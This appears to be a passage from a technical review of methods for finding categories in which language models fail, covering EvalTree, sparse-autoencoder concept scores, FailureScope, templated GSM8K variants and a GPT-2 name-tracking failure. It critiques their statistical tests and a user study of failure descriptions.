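3. A clustering algorithm splits the prompts into two to ten groups, choosing the number that separates them best. It then splits each group in the same way until no good split remains.
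4. GPT-4o mini names each group by summarising the names of the groups inside it.

The categories are normally built without the tested model's answers, so they are fixed before the results. The benchmark MMLU is an exception. It has no worked solutions, so GPT-4o mini wrote the reference answers. GPT-4o mini was also one of the models tested, so its mistakes could have shaped the categories used to evaluate it.

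The user chooses an accuracy threshold, and a binomial test at the 0.05 level checks whether the model's accuracy in each category is below that threshold. Starting at the top of the tree, the algorithm reports a category if it has at least five prompts, passes the test, and has no direct child of 20 or more prompts that fails the test. Otherwise, the algorithm moves down to the category's children. It doesn't go below a category it has reported, so the reported categories don't overlap.

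This rule gives the right answer in both versions of the arithmetic example. Suppose the threshold is the model's overall accuracy, 85%. Arithmetic has two children: unit conversion and the other 120 prompts. In the original case, arithmetic passes the test but the other 120 prompts don't, so the algorithm moves down and reports unit conversion. In the even case, where the model fails about 24% of the prompts in every kind of arithmetic, both children pass and the algorithm reports arithmetic.

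The requirement that every large child pass can also hide a broad weakness. If arithmetic had five children of 40 prompts, with nine or ten failures in each, the lowest p-value among them would be 0.067. No child would pass, so the algorithm wouldn't report arithmetic, even though its 48 failures in 200 prompts are far more than the threshold allows. To avoid this, a tree with many branches needs a lot of prompts in each.

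*EvalTree* doesn't correct for the number of categories it tests. The paper acknowledges this and leaves any adjustment to the choice of threshold. Lowering the accuracy threshold reduces false findings, because most categories are then well above it, but the user still doesn't know how many remain. The binomial test also assumes that prompts are independent, even though the clustering groups similar prompts together.

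The independence assumption is clearly wrong in the experiment on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model judged which of two models gave the better response. It judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and the binomial test counted the two judgments as separate observations. If the judge always picked the same response in both orders, this would double the apparent amount of evidence, which corresponds to a variance inflation factor of 2.

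### Held-out prompts and planted weaknesses

Despite these faults, the categories *EvalTree* found mostly held up on new prompts. *EvalTree* built a tree from 4,000 problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH and kept 1,000 for testing. It placed each test problem in the tree by comparing the problem's skill phrase with the clusters. Accuracy on the test problems in weak categories was generally below the threshold, and it fell further as the threshold was lowered. A tree built from MATH also separated weak areas from strong ones on another benchmark, CollegeMath.

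*EvalTree* compared these categories with those from TextDiff, which searches the failures freely, and QualEval, which sorts prompts into a single layer of skills. Llama 3.1 8B answered 48.7% of the MATH test problems correctly. The weaknesses that *EvalTree* found included polynomial equations with complex roots, where the model scored 16.7% on test problems, and recursive sequences, where it scored 25.0%. They also included properties of numbers in different numeral systems, where its 46.5% was barely below average. The model scored above average on the test problems for two of TextDiff's ten supposed weaknesses, matrices (60%) and geometric transformations (50%).

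Held-out accuracy can confirm a reported weakness, but it can't reveal the ones a method missed. To measure those, *EvalTree* simulated a model with ten known weaknesses. The simulated model answered an ordinary MATH problem correctly with a probability of 70%, and each planted weakness that a problem tested multiplied this by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.2, a problem that tested one weakness had a 14% chance of a correct answer. Each method then reported ten weaknesses:

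| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EvalTree* | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Precision is the average share of a reported category's problems that tested a planted weakness. Recall is the average share of a planted weakness's problems that the reported categories covered, and F1 combines the two. TextDiff and QualEval had almost perfect recall because they reported broad categories. For a planted weakness in Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients, they reported polynomials or equations in general, while the tree had a category for Vieta's formulas.

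These scores come from an easy case, since few real weaknesses cut accuracy from 70% to 14%. The paper also tested milder factors of 0.4 and 0.5, and the tree still did better than the other methods at most list lengths. But GPT-4o mini labeled which problems tested each planted weakness, and it had also written the skill phrases used to build the tree. Categories based on its own descriptions may match its later labels better than they would match a person's.

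The next experiment used the categories to choose training data. With the threshold at 40%, the tree gave nine weak categories for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. GPT-4o mini wrote 128 new questions and answers aimed at these categories, and training on them raised accuracy on the test problems from 48.7% to 52.4%. The 3.7-point gain was about two and a half times the gain from questions based on a general description of the benchmark. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science code, a different model's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.9%.

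The gains depended partly on how the tree was built. With a clustering method that always splits a group in two, instead of the paper's own, accuracy was about the same on MATH (52.9%) but only 33.4% on DS-1000. These accuracies cover the whole test set, so they don't show whether the nine targeted categories improved more than the rest. To tell whether a category was a real gap in training, an evaluator would need to measure accuracy on that category before and after the targeted training.

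### A weakness that came from the voters

A category can have a high failure rate because of how its answers were scored. *EvalTree* found an example in Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *EvalTree* ranked 64 models within each category of the tree and looked for categories where strong models ranked unexpectedly low. In a category about ethical and sensitive communication, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, two much weaker models.

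The category contained many toxic requests. An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of its prompts, compared with 4.7% of all prompts, a fold enrichment of 4.1. When the filter flagged only one of the two answers as toxic, voters preferred that answer 86.8% of the time in this category, compared with 50.9% across the whole benchmark. The stronger models often refused such requests, and voters voted against them for refusing.

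The second percentage may rest on few votes, because it matches 33 out of 38 exactly. Toxic requests may not explain the whole difference in rank, since the filter flagged only a fifth of the category, although it is known to miss many of them. Still, a more rigorous test wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the low ranking was real and the voters were judging something other than what the model developers wanted to measure.

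### Scoring thousands of concepts without a test

Bohacek and colleagues take their categories from inside a model. Each feature of a sparse autoencoder counts as a concept and has an automatically written label. For each concept, they compute an average of the model's scores on a benchmark, giving more weight to prompts on which the concept is more active:

concept score = Σ mᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here mᵢ is the model's score on prompt i, from 0 to 1, and sᵢ is the concept's average activation over the prompt's tokens. If a concept has activations of 6, 3 and 1 on three prompts, and the model scores 0 on the first and 1 on the other two, the concept score is 0.4. They then average a concept's scores over all the benchmarks in which it appears, and call the concept a "model gap" if the average is almost exactly zero.

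The main analysis covers Llama 3.1 8B on ten benchmarks. The model's lowest-scoring concepts included palindromes, cooking times, the formatting of historical dates and politely rejecting inappropriate requests. Some of the labels are misleading. One low-scoring concept was labelled as adjusting the contrast of images, although the model handles only text. Bohacek and colleagues found that this concept responded to text such as image metadata and Photoshop scripts.

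The method has no null hypothesis, so it can't distinguish a real gap from chance. Suppose a concept is active on only three prompts, and the model has an even chance of passing each. The model would fail all three one time in eight, and the concept would count as a gap. With tens of thousands of concepts, this could happen often. Bohacek and colleagues report more than 8,000 gaps out of about 45,000 concepts for Llama 3.1 8B, and more than 10,000 out of about 16,000 for Gemma 2 2B.

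The method finds so many gaps that its agreement with other tools is less impressive than it looks. AutoDetect, a tool that uses language models to search for weaknesses, divides its tests into 116 categories and found Llama 3.1 8B weak in 43 of them. Bohacek and colleagues matched their concepts to these categories and recovered 42 of the 43, but they also found gaps in all 73 other categories. Picking 115 of the 116 categories at random would also recover 42 or 43. For Gemma 2 2B, they flagged all 116.

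Bohacek and colleagues checked stability by repeating the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the prompts. The concept scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014, which shows that they don't depend on a few prompts. But any two of these samples share most of their prompts, so the check gives little evidence about new ones. They also warn that a concept may score low because it is active on hard questions. Matching prompts on difficulty could address this, but they leave that for future work.

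They also ran *EvalTree* on MATH for five models. It produced 4 "weakness profiles" for Gemma 2 2B, which got 5.3% of the problems right, and 71 for Llama 3.1 8B, which got 42.7% right. Each profile seems to be a separate list, one for each threshold that gave a result, so the counts don't mean that the stronger model has more weaknesses, and they can't be compared with a count of concepts.

The kinds of weakness are easier to compare. *EvalTree* reported that a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 was weak on Vieta's formulas and on operations with vectors and matrices. The low-scoring concepts for the same model included numerical answers in boxes, multi-digit numbers and blocks of C# code, although none of the ten main benchmarks tests programming. A developer could write training problems about Vieta's formulas, but it isn't clear how they would fix a weakness on boxed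 answers.

### Categories built from other models' failures

Prompts can also be grouped by which models fail them. *FailureScope* collected results from 18 models on 2,664 tasks in six benchmarks, then kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. It described each task mainly by which models failed it and, to a small extent, by the task's wording. A clustering algorithm sorted the tasks into 25 groups, and a language model named them.

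*FailureScope* leaves out one model at a time, rebuilds the groups from the failures of the other 17, and ranks the groups by how often the held-out model fails their tasks. This avoids testing a model on groups made from its own failures. It then measures how well a small sample of tasks can reproduce that ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

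| How the tasks were chosen | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From every group | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Evenly across benchmarks | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Where the outcome is most uncertain | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Sampling from every group works best with 50 tasks but has no advantage with 100 or more. The result at 50 is a little puzzling because the method is supposed to take at least three tasks from each group, which would require 75 tasks for 25 groups. So either the rebuilt sets had fewer groups or some groups got fewer than three tasks.

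The groups, including some of the clearest, may partly reflect scoring errors. The paper counts the tasks that at least one leading model failed. These include 98% of the tasks from the programming benchmark MBPP and 91% of those from MMLU, but only 8% of those from the science benchmark ARC-Challenge. All four leading models failed the same 836 tasks, 809 of which came from MBPP and MMLU. In a group of questions on business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% and the much older Llama-3 70B failed 7%. A fault in how the leading models' answers were scored seems more likely than such a large gap in knowledge.

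Twelve of the 18 models in *FailureScope* had no results on three of the six benchmarks, and the paper filled the gaps with each model's average. These averages made up over half of the entries in the table of results, which could make unrelated tasks look similar.

*FailureScope* includes a significance test, but it tests the clustering as a whole. The paper shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times and kept the original groups, which never fitted the shuffled data as well as the real data. However, the algorithm had chosen those groups to fit the real data, so they would fit it better than shuffled data even if the pattern were noise. A fair comparison would form new groups after every shuffle, which *FailureScope* didn't do because it would have taken too much computing.

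Another experiment used the most similar model's results to predict the held-out model's. The predictions had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. The AUC here is the chance that a group the model mostly fails gets a higher predicted failure rate than a group it mostly passes. A new model's weak groups are therefore fairly predictable, though the majority vote also does quite well, so part of this predictability comes from tasks that are hard for nearly every model.

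### How much of a model's failure has a name

All of these methods assume that failures concentrate in categories that someone could name. The groups in *FailureScope* give some reason to doubt this, because tasks can share a pattern of failures without sharing anything a reader would recognise. In a check on an earlier version with 15 groups, a second language model judged that 93% of the sampled tasks in the arithmetic groups matched their group's name, but only 55% did overall and 30% in the parts of the largest group.

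Stringham and colleagues used existing categories, namely the subjects in MMLU and the 49 school standards in MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 mathematics problems for children up to about age 14. They counted a category as worth warning users about if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. They also measured coverage, the share of all the model's errors that fall in the category.

| Model and questions | Categories above the cut-off | Share of all errors |
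|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 on MMLU mathematics | 5 (every subject) | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 on MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 on MathCAMPS | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o on MathCAMPS | 1 | 11.2% |

A category's fold enrichment is its coverage divided by its share of the prompts. If the school standards are about equal in size, each has about 2% of the problems, so GPT-4o's one weak standard has a fold enrichment of about 5.5. GPT-3.5's five weak standards together have a fold enrichment of about 3.7. In MMLU mathematics, every subject is above the cut-off, so the subjects as a group have a fold enrichment of exactly 1. The model is bad at mathematics, but the cut-off doesn't single out any subject. A competitive test would still compare the subjects with one another.

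The models therefore have identifiable weaknesses, but these don't explain most of the errors on MathCAMPS, especially for the stronger model. Stringham and colleagues did not test the categories for significance. With about 100 problems per standard, an observed failure rate of a third has a 95% interval from roughly 24% to 43%, so a standard close to the cut-off could easily be misclassified. They also left out one standard on which accuracy was 0%, which should be checked because it is either the clearest weakness in the data or a set of faulty problems.

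They then checked whether automatic tools could find the named weaknesses without being given the labels. A language model rated how well each tool's descriptions matched the known categories, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and its ratings agreed closely with a person's. In the best tool, GPT-4o received all the failed prompts and described what they had in common. This tool scored between 2.9 and 3.9 on MathCAMPS, depending on the tested model and on whether GPT-4o also saw that model's reasoning. A more elaborate method that clusters prompts by meaning never scored above 3.25 on any dataset. The ratings measure only whether a tool found the known weaknesses, so a tool could add any number of false ones without lowering its rating.

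### Failures that depend on one number

Stronger models fail so rarely on easy benchmarks that a category may contain only a few failures. Kim and colleagues studied this situation using nine templates based on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. Each template is a word problem with blanks for names and numbers, and filling the blanks in different ways gives about 100,000 versions. They had three small models answer every version many times, and counted a version as a failure for a model if the majority vote over its answers was wrong.

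The failures were highly concentrated on particular values in each problem. In a problem about a juggler, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came when an area was 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. In a third, about making coffee with a given ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came when the ratio had one cup of water. In those cases, the model tended to convert cups into teaspoons, although only the ratio is needed to solve the problem.

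A category test would have trouble detecting the failure in the coffee problem. The model's mistake is a unit conversion, but a careful labeller wouldn't put the problem in "unit conversion", because solving it requires none. All of its versions would get the same label, perhaps "ratios", and that category would have a very low failure rate. "One cup of water" describes the pattern, but nobody would have thought of that category before seeing the failures. Kelly and colleagues found that most failing families in *Humanity's First Exam* fail on only one of four versions, which also suggests that a label shared by all versions can miss what triggers a failure.

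Kim and colleagues measure concentration as the distance between the distribution of failures over a blank's values and an even distribution. The distance is 0 if every value has the same number of failures and close to 1 if one value out of many has them all. The largest distance for a template was often about 0.9. The distance tends to be high when there are few failures, even if they are random. If 30 failures fell at random on a blank with 60 values, more than half of the values would have none and the distance would average about 0.6. Shuffling the failures among the versions would give a proper baseline, but this isn't necessary for the most extreme cases, where one value has over 80% of the failures.

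The concentration was weaker where errors were more common. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed 2.6% of the versions of one template, compared with 0.3% or less on the other three templates reported, and its largest distance on that template was 0.21. Kim and colleagues used the pattern to direct their sampling toward versions likely to fail. This let them estimate the failure rate with up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling, but it saved almost no runs on the template with the 2.6% failure rate.

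All three models are small, and Kim and colleagues left out model-template pairs with too few failures to analyse. Larger models may have similar isolated faults at rates too low for this method to detect. Evaluators should include properties of the numbers and wording among their categories, as well as subjects and skills.

### One word that breaks GPT-2

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found such a property by accident. They gave GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, 300 sentences of the form "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A program generated the sentences from lists of names, places and eight objects. The model failed 61 of them.

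The model failed 42 of the 45 sentences in which the object was "the keys", and 19 of the other 255. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 8.8 × 10⁻³³. The fold enrichment is 4.6, close to the maximum of 4.9 for a model that fails 20% of its prompts. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi noticed the category only after they saw the results. But the eight objects were fixed in advance, so correcting for eight tests is enough, and this makes no difference to a p-value this small. The finding also held on new sentences generated with five different random seeds, where the model failed between 75% and 93% of the sentences about keys.

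The researchers first looked for an explanation inside the model. They tested each of 24,576 sparse autoencoder features for a difference in activity between failed and successful sentences. After Holm's correction, 146 were significant. The strongest was labeled as relating to cryptographic keys and was almost inactive unless the sentence contained "the keys". This suggested a simple explanation, that the word activates a representation of encryption, which interferes with tracking the names.

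The explanation failed when tested. Removing the feature's contribution from the model's activity should have restored the right answers, but accuracy on the 45 sentences fell from three correct (6.7%) to two (4.4%). The feature was also the strongest in only one of the five runs with different seeds. Holm's correction had worked, since the association between the feature and failure was real, but the feature wasn't the cause, or at least not one that works alone at that point in the model.

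A simpler explanation may be that "the keys to" is often followed by "the", as in "the keys to the house", which the scoring would count as a failure even if the model had kept track of the names. The 146 significant features are probably not separate findings. Sentences about keys make up 69% of the failures, so any feature that responds to the word "keys" will be associated with failure.

### Whether people can use the categories

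A list of weak categories is also meant to help users decide when not to trust a model. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, people who had learned a model's failure patterns did no better at answering MMLU questions with its help. Stringham and colleagues suspected accuracy on the questions was the wrong measure, because someone may know the model is likely to be wrong and still have no better answer, so they asked people to judge whether to use the model for each question.

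Twenty people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, judged 20 questions, read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large compared with the variation between people (p = 0.0009). The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

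The descriptions failed for some subjects. For questions on general facts, the share of correct judgments rose from 13% to 87%. It fell from 64% to 12% for questions on moral scenarios, and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Stringham and colleagues found that people had matched these questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. A person who reads "the model is weak at unit conversion" has to decide, as the labeller does, which prompts the category includes.
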